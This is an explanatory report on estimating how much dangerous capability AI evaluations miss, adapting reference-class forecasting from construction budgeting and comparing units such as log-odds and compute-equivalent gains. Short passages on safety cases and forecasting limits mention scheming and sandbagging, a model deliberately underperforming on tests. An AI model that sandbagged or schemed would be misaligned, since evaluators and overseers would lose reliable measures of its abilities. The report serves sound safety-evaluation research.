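# Estimating hidden AI capability from past gains after release

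## What evaluations miss, and how past cases could be used to estimate it

Developers, governments and independent testers run evaluations to learn whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur to make a pathogen. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Testers have limited time for elicitation, the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can on a task, and people who used a model afterwards have often got better results from it than its testers did. Hidden headroom is the difference between the score a model obtained in an evaluation and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation, within a stated budget and period.

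A language model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Post-training enhancements can improve a model's performance without training a new one from scratch. The easiest is a better prompt, the text that a user gives the model. A prompt may ask for a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop, so that it can type a command, read the result and try again. Fine-tuning changes the weights through a further, shorter round of training on chosen examples. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists other enhancements in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including generating several answers and keeping the best.

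Suppose a developer decides that a score of 50% on a set of 100 hacking tasks would be alarming, then tests its new model on them. The testers spend two weeks on the prompt, use a plain scaffold and allow one attempt per task. The model solves 20 tasks, and the developer releases it. The test doesn't show how well the same weights would do with a better scaffold. If they would score 35%, the hidden headroom is 15 points and the decision to release the model was sound. If they would score 55%, the developer has released a model that it should have held back under its own rule.

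The developer lacks a prior, which is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity before seeing evidence specific to the present case. A prior for hidden headroom might put a 70% chance on less than 15 points and a 4% chance on more than 30. Earlier models were also tested, released and later improved, so their histories are the natural source for such a distribution.

### Three reasons why a score rises later

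Discussions of headroom often run together three quantities that depend on different people and grow at different speeds.

Under-elicitation is capability that a test missed but that the methods available on the day would have found with more effort. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives examples in its elicitation guidelines, such as agent software that mistakenly cuts off the task instructions, a model that submits an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget unspent, and refusals that a little fine-tuning would remove.

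New-method gain is the capability that techniques invented after the test will add. It is zero on the day of the test and grows over time, and even the most careful testers could not uncover it in advance.

A developer upgrade is an improvement that a developer makes by training its model further and releasing the result as a new version. In an experiment published alongside the guidelines, METR (2024) distinguishes these upgrades from improvements that malicious or reckless outsiders might make, particularly with stolen weights. The distinction matters because a developer controls when it upgrades its model and can test each upgrade before anyone else uses it.

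For a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, under-elicitation accounts for most of what evaluations miss, provided that the developer retests within months. Outsiders can change the prompt and the scaffold, but can fine-tune the model only if the developer sells that service. New methods have only a few months to accumulate before the next test, so the developer can account for upgrades by retesting on time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025 as part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, takes this approach. Developers who sign it update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. They complete a new risk assessment before releasing any deliberate change that calls for an updated report. They also describe the techniques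 they intend to use on the model over the next six months, so a regulator can consider planned upgrades as well as past ones.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and the relevant period lasts as long as people use the model. New-method gain then becomes the most important kind of gain, and fine-tuning by outsiders replaces the developer's own upgrades. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that better scaffolds or post-training could make openly released models much more dangerous over time, and that a developer probably cannot build a test team to substitute for the entire machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting and monitoring the improvements. Even a carefully built prior would be unsuitable for such a release if it covered only six months.

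Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access to it as they would to an open model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. A developer that relies on the short period between tests therefore also relies on its security.

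### Why evaluators want a number

A low score gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because the testers' methods may have kept the model from solving tasks it is capable of. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this with CyberSecEval 2, a standard public test of finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of flaw. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

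*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains that evaluators cannot keep eliciting until nothing remains to find, because there is always some way to improve a model's score. Its standard is the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out, but it finds no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough. It considers a conservative rule of putting in more effort, weighted by quality, than any attacker would, but judges that the added safety would not justify the burden. It leaves the right amount of elicitation as an open question.

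Wherever testers stop, some headroom remains, and the decision depends on how much. Developers already act on implicit guesses about it. The DeepMind paper describes the current practice of setting safety buffers either in months of calendar time or in "effective compute", which combines the computation spent on training with improvements in method. In either unit, the size of the buffer needs a justification.

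*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. One way to argue that an AI system will not scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend, is to show that it lacks the necessary abilities. According to the paper, this requires elicitation to come close to the ceiling of what the system can do. Otherwise, evaluators must know how to extrapolate from the observed score to the ceiling, for example from historical knowledge of how elicitation techniques have improved. The paper also calls the science of elicitation nascent and notes that the best techniques keep changing.

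The European Commission's code includes a similar idea. It requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but it does not specify the margin's size or a formula for calculating it.

A prior based on how earlier tests turned out can estimate the probability of a gain of more than 30 points, but it cannot show that 30 points is a ceiling. Barnett and Thiergart would object to the exercise because they hold that no evaluation can establish an upper bound as long as testers measure capability by observed behaviour, since there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be. This objection rules out certainty about the largest possible gain, but it does not rule out estimating probabilities from past cases. It remains a serious problem for estimates of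 very large gains, which have few or no past examples and include the most dangerous outcomes.

### Reference-class forecasting

Forecasters in other fields have faced a similar problem for decades. Their good-faith estimates tend to err in a known direction, and they have finished cases to compare against. They use reference-class forecasting, which bases a forecast on a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one.

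The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story of Kahneman's that shows how it works. Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall comparable teams at the same stage. He recalled that about 40% of them had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Asked whether this team was better, he rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

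The expert had made two forecasts from the same knowledge. An inside-view forecast is based on the plan, resources and foreseeable obstacles of the case at hand. An outside-view forecast leaves out those details and is based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Tversky attributed much forecasting error to neglecting the outcomes of similar cases.

Testers of AI models mostly take an inside view, judging a model from the details of its own runs. In its guidelines, METR asks them to read the failed runs, separate failures with an obvious fix from those without one, and then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR acknowledges that this judgment rests on experience and informed guesses. Testers taking an outside view would check how often earlier teams who could have made the same declaration turned out to be wrong, and by how much. METR also recommends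 that another team later try to beat the score, and that someone compare the projected performance with what the model eventually achieved. If evaluators kept these results, they could use them to build a reference class.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be comparable.
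2. Establish the probability distribution of the outcome of interest across the class.
3. Compare the present project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For construction budgets, the outcome is the cost overrun, the amount by which the final cost exceeded the estimate, as a share of the estimate. The third step yields an uplift, a percentage that planners add to the estimate. If *F*(*x*) is the share of past projects whose overrun was at most *x*, and α is the probability of going over budget that planners will accept, then the uplift *u* is the 1 − α quantile of past overruns, so *F*(*u*) = 1 − α.

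Flyvbjerg worked this out for the UK Department for Transport with a class of 172 completed road projects. For a road with an estimated cost of £100 million, the figures give these budgets:

| Accepted risk of going over budget | Uplift | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 15% | £115 million |
| 20% | 32% | £132 million |
| 10% | 45% | £145 million |

Reducing the risk from 50% to 20% takes 17 points of uplift, and reducing it to 10% takes another 13, so each point of risk reduction takes more uplift as the risk gets lower.

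Applied to the invented example, the rule uses the score gains of earlier models instead of overruns. The model scored 20% and the alarm threshold is 50%, so the developer needs to know what share of comparable past cases gained 30 points or more. If it accepts a 10% risk, the model passes only when that share is below 10%. Choosing a unit for gains is a separate difficulty, since ten points mean something different at 5% than at 50%. In a 2023 survey of enhancements that produce such gains, Tom Davidson and colleagues converted the gains into equivalent amounts of training computation.

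Choosing α requires a judgment about the consequences of error. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level only for investors who will bear a high risk or who fund many projects, because savings on one project can cover overruns on another. For stand-alone projects, he recommends the 80th to 90th percentile. Dangerous capabilities resemble stand-alone projects, because overestimating one model does not undo the harm from underestimating another. This is a reason to use the upper quantiles, but they are also the hardest to estimate from a short list of past cases.

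Forecasters who know something special about their own case may depart from the class, under restrictions. Flyvbjerg allows a lower uplift only to managers with evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did in the past. The equivalent for an evaluator would be proof, beyond a feeling of thoroughness, that its elicitation leaves less behind than other teams' did. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, offer a more graded method. The forecaster makes an intuitive guess, estimates the correlation *r* between such guesses and actual outcomes, and then pulls the guess towards the class average:

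corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (guess − class average)

In their example, a planner guesses that a railway will cost $4 billion, when comparable railways cost $7 billion on average. If *r* were 0.5, the corrected estimate would be $5.5 billion. If *r* were zero, it would be the $7 billion average, whatever the planner guessed. No one has yet measured *r* for evaluators' guesses about headroom, which would require checking many such guesses against later results.

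Flyvbjerg concedes that an outside view may fail to predict extreme outcomes beyond anything in the class, because it rests on history. In *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019) collected 274 hydro-electric dams, 269 of them with cost data. The median overrun was 32%, the mean 96% and the largest 5,142%. Their uplift for an 80% chance of staying within budget is 104%, which roughly doubles the estimate, while the worst dam cost about 52 times its estimate. They suggest that 20 to 30 past projects are enough to get started. A random draw of 25 from those 269 dams would leave out the worst one about nine times in ten, and a planner with only that sample would have no hint that such an overrun was possible.

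The difficulty is greater for AI, because the history of eliciting language models is short and the technology changes from year to year, so even the choice of reference class is contentious. The ordinary record may also lack one kind of extreme case, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Balesni and colleagues and Barnett and Thiergart both discuss this possibility. Past gains from better prompts and scaffolds are little guide to how much such a model would be holding back.

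The analogy with construction also fails because a road's cost is known once the road is finished, but nobody ever finishes eliciting a model. The best score to date is only a lower bound on the model's capability, so every past case understates the headroom by an unknown amount, which tends to be larger for recent models. Any usable record must therefore give the date of each score and the effort that went into it.

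### What qualifies as a case

A past episode belongs in the reference class for hidden headroom if it meets four conditions:

1. Both scores come from the same weights or, where the question concerns further training, from versions of the same base model, meaning the model as it stood after its main training run and before any fine-tuning.
2. Both scores refer to the same tasks under the same scoring rule.
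3. The second score used a later method, or a better one that already existed at the time of the first.
4. The record gives both scores, both dates and both budgets, including the number of attempts, the computation spent and, if possible, the testers' working time.

The dates show whether a gain came from under-elicitation, because the better method was already available at the first test, or from a method that appeared later. The budgets separate the effect of a better method from the effect of more attempts. In the CyberSecEval example, the new scaffold reached 71% with one attempt per task, and allowing more attempts raised the score to 100%. If the record included only the 5% and the 100%, the whole gain would be wrongly attributed to the scaffold. Flyvbjerg and Budzier similarly say that forecasters of building projects must measure every overrun in the class, and the project at hand,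 from the same baseline. The most common error they see is using overruns measured from a late contract price to forecast from an early estimate, which makes the margin too small.

Cases where a later team tried hard and found no gain are as informative as successes, and a reference class without them would exaggerate the typical headroom. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, though its stated reasons are to avoid duplicated work and to refine its collective approach.

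METR's experiment comes close to the ideal record. The team assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and hard science questions, and used none of them to develop its agents. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, about the length of a short word), by which point performance had levelled off. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model, so METR could not have attributed a difference in score to post-training alone. With one simple scaffold, the raw GPT-4 base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then gave the June version better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Its score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically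 significant.

This study yields two cases that belong in different classes. The rise from 5% to 30% came from a developer upgrade, while the rise from 30% to 38% came from one team's further work on an unchanged model. Combining them would suggest that GPT-4 had 33 percentage points of hidden capability, when outsiders with access only to the released version saw perhaps eight.

METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably exaggerates the first gain. It also kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had shown some success on them, which may inflate differences between agents in that range of ability. But it lacked full access to the weights, left several obvious techniques untried, and expected substantial room for further gains. Two ready-made public agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a change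 of method can also lower a score.

Most published scores come with far less documentation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how they were elicited is really a claim about one testing configuration, and it describes such claims as typical of the literature. A score reported this way cannot be the starting point of a case, because nobody can tell whether a later, higher score came from a better method or only from a larger budget.

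## Counting gains in a common unit

Each case in a reference class has two scores, and an evaluator has to reduce them to one number before comparing cases. Subtracting one from the other works badly. A ten-point gain from 5% to 15% triples the number of tasks a model solves, while a ten-point gain from 45% to 55% raises it by only about a fifth. A model at 95% can gain at most five points, however good its new scaffold is. Point gains also transfer badly between models. Project Naptime's scaffold added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score, and the same gain would take a model that starts at 45% to 111%.

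### Log-odds

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a model that solves 20% of its tasks has odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds gain is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds. For a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

log-odds gain = ln(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)) − ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁))

| Rise | Gain in points | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Log-odds gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
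| 5% to 15% | 10 | −2.94 | −1.73 | 1.21 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 95% to 99% | 4 | 2.94 | 4.60 | 1.65 |

On this scale, the rise from 5% to 15% is three times as large as the rise from 45% to 55%, and a four-point rise near 100% is larger than both.

Many formulas would stretch the two ends of the scale, but the theory of human testing gives a reason to prefer log-odds. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. An increase in ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question, easy or hard, as a transferable unit requires. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, explains that this holds only if success rises equally steeply with ability on every question. Real benchmarks (standard public tests)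 rarely meet that condition, so the log-odds gain is an approximation.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Some benchmarks have no success rate at all. They grade a model on how well it predicts the next word, for example, and log-odds cannot put such a result beside a score on an exam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a unit that would cover every benchmark and chose training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Their compute-equivalent gain takes four steps:

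1. Measure the score *p* of a model with training compute *C* and no enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model with the same training compute *C* and the enhancement.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model would need to reach *p\** without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If a model with a better prompt matches a plain model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. This definition assumes that developers divide training compute optimally between model size and the amount of training text.

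Davidson and colleagues worked from published scores rather than running experiments. Usually they looked for a small enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's is then a lower bound on the gain. Where a paper gave plain scores at three or more sizes and a simple curve fitted them, they could read *C′* off the curve. When a benchmark offered several pairs of models, they generally kept the pair with the highest ratio. This is sensible because the highest lower bound is the most informative, but it also favours pairs in which the small model scored well by chance.

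Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5 on some benchmark, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The cost of inference, meaning the computation spent on running the model, ranged from unchanged to 100 times higher or more. Five of their entries show the spread:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
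| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toolformer: fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates; no real gain on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verification: a fine-tuned model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Above 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| AlphaCode: six techniques for producing and choosing programs to submit | About 6 on coding problems | 0.45% | Under 2 times |
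| LATS: a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Above 10 on coding problems | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | Above 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These figures describe techniques from 2020 to 2023, applied to models no later than GPT-4. Developers have since trained newer models to use some of these techniques by default. An evaluator in 2026 who added the survey's full gain for step-by-step reasoning to a model that already reasons step by step would count that gain twice.

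### Why one method scored 1,700 and 5

The survey's strangest estimates are for Minerva, a set of Google models. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made them by further training existing PaLM models on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from this extra training at 1,700 on MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics problems up to competition level, and 5 on GSM8K, which has easier word problems.

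The published scores show how that happened. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (also called weights). All three learned from the same amount of text, so training compute rose roughly in proportion to size.

| Benchmark | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 14.1% |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 16.2% |

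The smallest model gained almost the same number of points on both benchmarks, 12.6 on MATH and 12.1 on GSM8K. The difference lies in what PaLM gained from size. A straight line through its three MATH scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, rises by about 4 points for every tenfold increase. On GSM8K the line rises by about 29. If *d* is the number of points by which the enhanced model beats the line and *b* is the line's rise per tenfold increase in compute, then:

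compute-equivalent gain = 10^(*d* / *b*)

On MATH, *d* is 12.8 and *b* is 4.0, so the exponent *d*/*b* is 3.2 and the gain is about 1,600, close to the survey's figure. On GSM8K, *d* is 10.9 and *b* is 28.6, so the gain is 2.4. The GSM8K gain is about 6 for the 62-billion-parameter model and about 1 for the largest model, so the survey's figure of 5 is in the right range. Because the exponent is divided by *b*, even a modest improvement produces an enormous gain on a benchmark where scale hardly helps. For example, the same MATH line gives a gain of roughly 500,000 for the 62-billion-parameter model.

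Most of the 1,700 is extrapolated. Minerva 8B outscored PaLM 540B on MATH, which supports a gain of at least 67, the ratio of their sizes. The rest comes from extending the line to a PaLM some 25 times larger than any Google trained. The estimate also depends on fitting a straight line to PaLM's percentage scores. Fitting the line to their log-odds instead gives an S-shaped curve that can accelerate away from zero. This cuts the MATH gain to about 200 and puts GSM8K at about 5. Davidson and colleagues called some of their own estimates implausibly high and suspected the straight-line model was the cause.

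Minerva 8B's log-odds gains are 2.4 on MATH and 1.5 on GSM8K, so both could be included in the same reference class without one dominating the other.

### Where the ratio has no clear meaning

The models available for comparison also cause problems. Two of the survey's thirteen estimates compared models from different families. One compared Orca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations, with ChatGPT, which had a different architecture and different training data. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute, so the survey estimated it at 4 to 24 times Orca's and used a midpoint of about 10 as the gain.

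Undertrained models inflate the ratio even within one family. PaLM 540B was trained on too little text for its size, so it scored lower than it should have for its compute. Comparing enhanced smaller PaLMs with it therefore overstates the gains from the enhancements. The survey's chain-of-thought estimates fell sharply when Davidson and colleagues recalculated them using models whose size and training text were probably better balanced.

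In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to build a forecast on the survey's unit and came to doubt it. They note that the ratio could be infinite on a benchmark where larger models do worse. The survey itself contains a milder case. On one benchmark, a model with 175 billion parameters scored below one with 52 billion, and the formula gave 0.05, which implies that the enhancement did harm, even though it had added more than ten points to the larger model's score.

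*C′* may not exist for agents, because a bare language model produces text and cannot run a command on a server, however much compute is used to train it. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent with another. The missing estimates are a serious gap for a prior about dangerous capabilities, because tests of hacking and autonomous work are mostly run on agents.

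Training compute has also become a poorer measure since 2023. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of articles by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the unit to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. It puts the gain from GPT-4o to its reasoning counterpart o1 at about 9 on a test of graduate-level science questions and around 10 overall, with a range from 1 to 100. The group had too few data points to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families, and no compute estimates for Gemini.

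A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports one that added known improvements to a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured the compute each one saved in reaching the same prediction error. This gives a clean ratio at a small scale, but many post-training enhancements only start working in large models, where such experiments cost far more.

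Developers who set safety buffers in months must also convert compute-equivalent gains into time, and estimates of the yearly rate of progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay, cites a price-based estimate that better methods make models about 3 times more compute-efficient each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the smallest training run that reaches each level of capability and estimates a 60-fold gain per year. A tenfold compute-equivalent gain equals about two years of progress at the slower rate and seven months at the faster.

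### Time horizons, score trends and cost

METR reports capability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks and times them. It then runs each model six times per task, fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

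The curve relates this unit to log-odds. If *h* is the model's horizon, *t* the human time for a task and α the steepness of the curve, then the log-odds of success on that task are α(ln *h* − ln *t*). An enhancement that multiplies the horizon by *k* without changing the steepness adds α ln *k* to the log-odds on every task, whatever its length. If α is 1, doubling the horizon adds 0.69.

Time horizons work for agents, and people without a statistical background can understand them. METR has already used them to look for headroom. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the developers' own coding scaffolds with METR's simpler defaults on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and finds no sign that the specialised scaffolds did better.

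The human timings are the weak part of the time horizon measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in them as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate of doubling changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is fairly good news for measuring headroom, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another.

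Equal ratios between time horizons still don't represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An evaluator who recorded both as equal tenfold gains would overstate the easier one. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described such capabilities as getting harder to measure. METR has replaced its first suite with a larger one, and a gain calculated from horizons measured on different suites is not valid.

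For most purposes, Lifland and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of tracking one fixed model's raw score on one relevant benchmark as methods improve. This needs no theory of scaling and works well within a single benchmark. But it doesn't help pool results from several benchmarks, which is necessary when building a prior from scarce cases.

Comparing cost at equal accuracy captures gains that none of the score-based units measure. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, swapping the scaffold around the same model changed the tokens used per solved task by up to 40 times, while the success rate moved by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the margin of error. These scaffolds are nearly identical on a log-odds scale, but the cheaper one may be worth a great deal to someone on a fixed budget, who can spend the savings on more attempts.

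### Every gain needs a budget

A model's score depends on how much computation it uses. Minerva 8B solved 14.1% of the MATH problems with one answer each. When Lewkowycz and colleagues had it write 256 solutions to each problem and submit the most common answer, it solved 25.4%. The weights were the same, so the log-odds gain of 0.73 came entirely from the extra computation. Whether this gain counts as hidden headroom depends on whether the evaluator's stated budget would cover 256 solutions per problem.

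Reasoning models make this harder to overlook. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking as without it, and Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the longer thinking and half to the training. Lifland and colleagues add that spending on enhancements has tended to rise over time, so a trend that ignores this rise overstates how fast the methods themselves are improving.

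Each entry in a reference class needs to state the rule for choosing among attempts as well as the budget, because some papers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That rule is fair for an attacker who can check whether a break-in worked, but misleading for someone who is following instructions for a dangerous laboratory procedure and cannot tell the good answer from the bad ones. The realistic budget also depends on the threat. Davidson and colleagues note that inference costs matter little for doing something once but a lot for doing it at scale.

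### The unit for a prior

For a prior over hidden headroom, the log-odds gain at a stated inference budget is the best choice available. It needs only two scores on the same tasks, where the compute-equivalent gain needs a whole family of models, and it applies to agents. It also converts back into a score that never exceeds 100%. If the model under test scores *p* and a past case gained *g*, the projected score is:

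*p′* = *p*·e^*g* / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^*g*)

In the invented example, the gap between the model's 20% and the alarm threshold of 50% is ln 4, or 1.39, in log-odds. METR's further work raised GPT-4 from 30% to 38%, a gain of 0.36, which would take the developer's model to 26%. Project Naptime's single-attempt gain of 3.84 would take the developer's model to 92%.

The main drawback of log-odds is that they are infinite at scores of 0% and 100%. The usual fix, adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, keeps the numbers finite but makes them depend on the size of the test. A model that solves none of 20 tasks gets −3.71, while one that solves none of 100 gets −5.30. Log-odds are also noisy at low scores above zero. With 100 independent tasks, their standard error is about 0.46 at a score of 5% and 0.20 at 50%. The record should keep the raw counts so that later analysts can weight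 the cases properly.

Averaging scores across tasks also understates the gain. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy for a model, with log-odds of 2, and half are hard, with log-odds of −2. The overall score is 50%. An enhancement that adds 1 to the log-odds on every task raises the overall score to 61%, a gain of 0.45 in log-odds. The same improvement therefore looks smaller on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty than on a uniform one, so scores for individual tasks are useful when testers release them.

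Long tasks distort log-odds gains in the other direction. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* treats a long task as a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If an enhancement raises reliability on each step from 90% to 95%, the log-odds gain on single-step tasks is 0.75. On tasks with 20 such steps, success rises from 12% to 36%, a log-odds gain of 1.40. Cases from question-and-answer benchmarks may therefore understate how much the same enhancement would help an agent.

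Log-odds also don't measure danger. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 84% are both gains of about 1.65. The first rise may determine whether an attacker succeeds if they can try a thousand times and check each result, but it hardly matters to an attacker who gets a single attempt.

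## Gains from prompts, chain of thought and further training

Chain of thought is the best-known case of an ability that testers missed because they were not using the right prompt. Users already put a few example problems with their answers in front of a question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) also wrote out the working. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. Given eight examples like this, a large enough model writes out its own working before answering the next question.

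On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models, with no change to their weights. Wei and colleagues then tested simpler explanations for the gain. Having the models write only an equation barely helped. Having them write a row of dots as long as the equation, to test whether extra computation was enough, left the score about the same as with ordinary prompting. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not improve the score either, so the gain did not come just from the examples reminding the model of useful facts. Examples by three different writers all beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin, so the method did not depend on one particular wording.

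Chain-of-thought prompting didn't help models with far fewer than about 100 billion parameters, and it made some worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. It also helped very little, or hurt, on problems that take a single step. A team that tried out new prompts on a small, cheap model with easy questions would have concluded that chain of thought was useless, and could have dropped it.

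Researchers had already prompted models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" in 2021, before chain of thought became well known. For a model tested in 2020, the improvement was a new-method gain, but by 2023 a tester who left the technique out was under-eliciting.

### How large the gain was

Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain of chain of thought above 9 on many benchmarks. On GSM8K, chain of thought improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than growing it to 540 billion parameters, about 9 times the size, would have. On a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several words, it improved even the 8-billion-parameter model more than growing it to 540 billion would have, which puts the gain above 67. Chain of thought used up to ten times as much compute per answer, because the working was up to ten times as long as the answer.

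The second estimate, from newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, is far lower. On seven benchmarks the gain ranged from 1.2 to 2, with a median of 1.4. Part of the drop reflects PaLM's training on too little text, but the tasks also changed. The seven benchmarks test knowledge, common sense and reading, with little mathematics. The eighth, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, gave a meaningless ratio of 0.05. Because the two estimates differ in both models and tasks, comparing them can't show which mattered more.

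The strongest evidence on which tasks benefit from chain of thought comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with answering directly, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. The mean gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin through several flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, the average score rose from 45.5% without chain of thought to 56.9% with it. On all other tasks, it rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

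The rise in log-odds is 0.46 on the first group and 0.03 on the rest, though the effect on a particular task can be much larger. When Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 benchmarks themselves, the biggest improvements were 41.6 points on MATH and 66.9 on GSM8K. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

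Most of the benefit of chain of thought was traced to carrying out calculations rather than planning them. Models did better still when they wrote a formal plan and passed it to a separate program to solve, so chain of thought alone did not show the best they could do on these tasks.

The baseline in these comparisons is also lower than an evaluator's would be. Sprague and colleagues compared chain of thought with prompts that told the model to answer immediately, but by 2024 ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 (Meta's open-weight model) worked through reasoning problems step by step without being told to. An evaluator who just asked the question would already have seen much of the gain, so the 12-point average overstates what such a test would have missed.

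### How much of the gain training has absorbed

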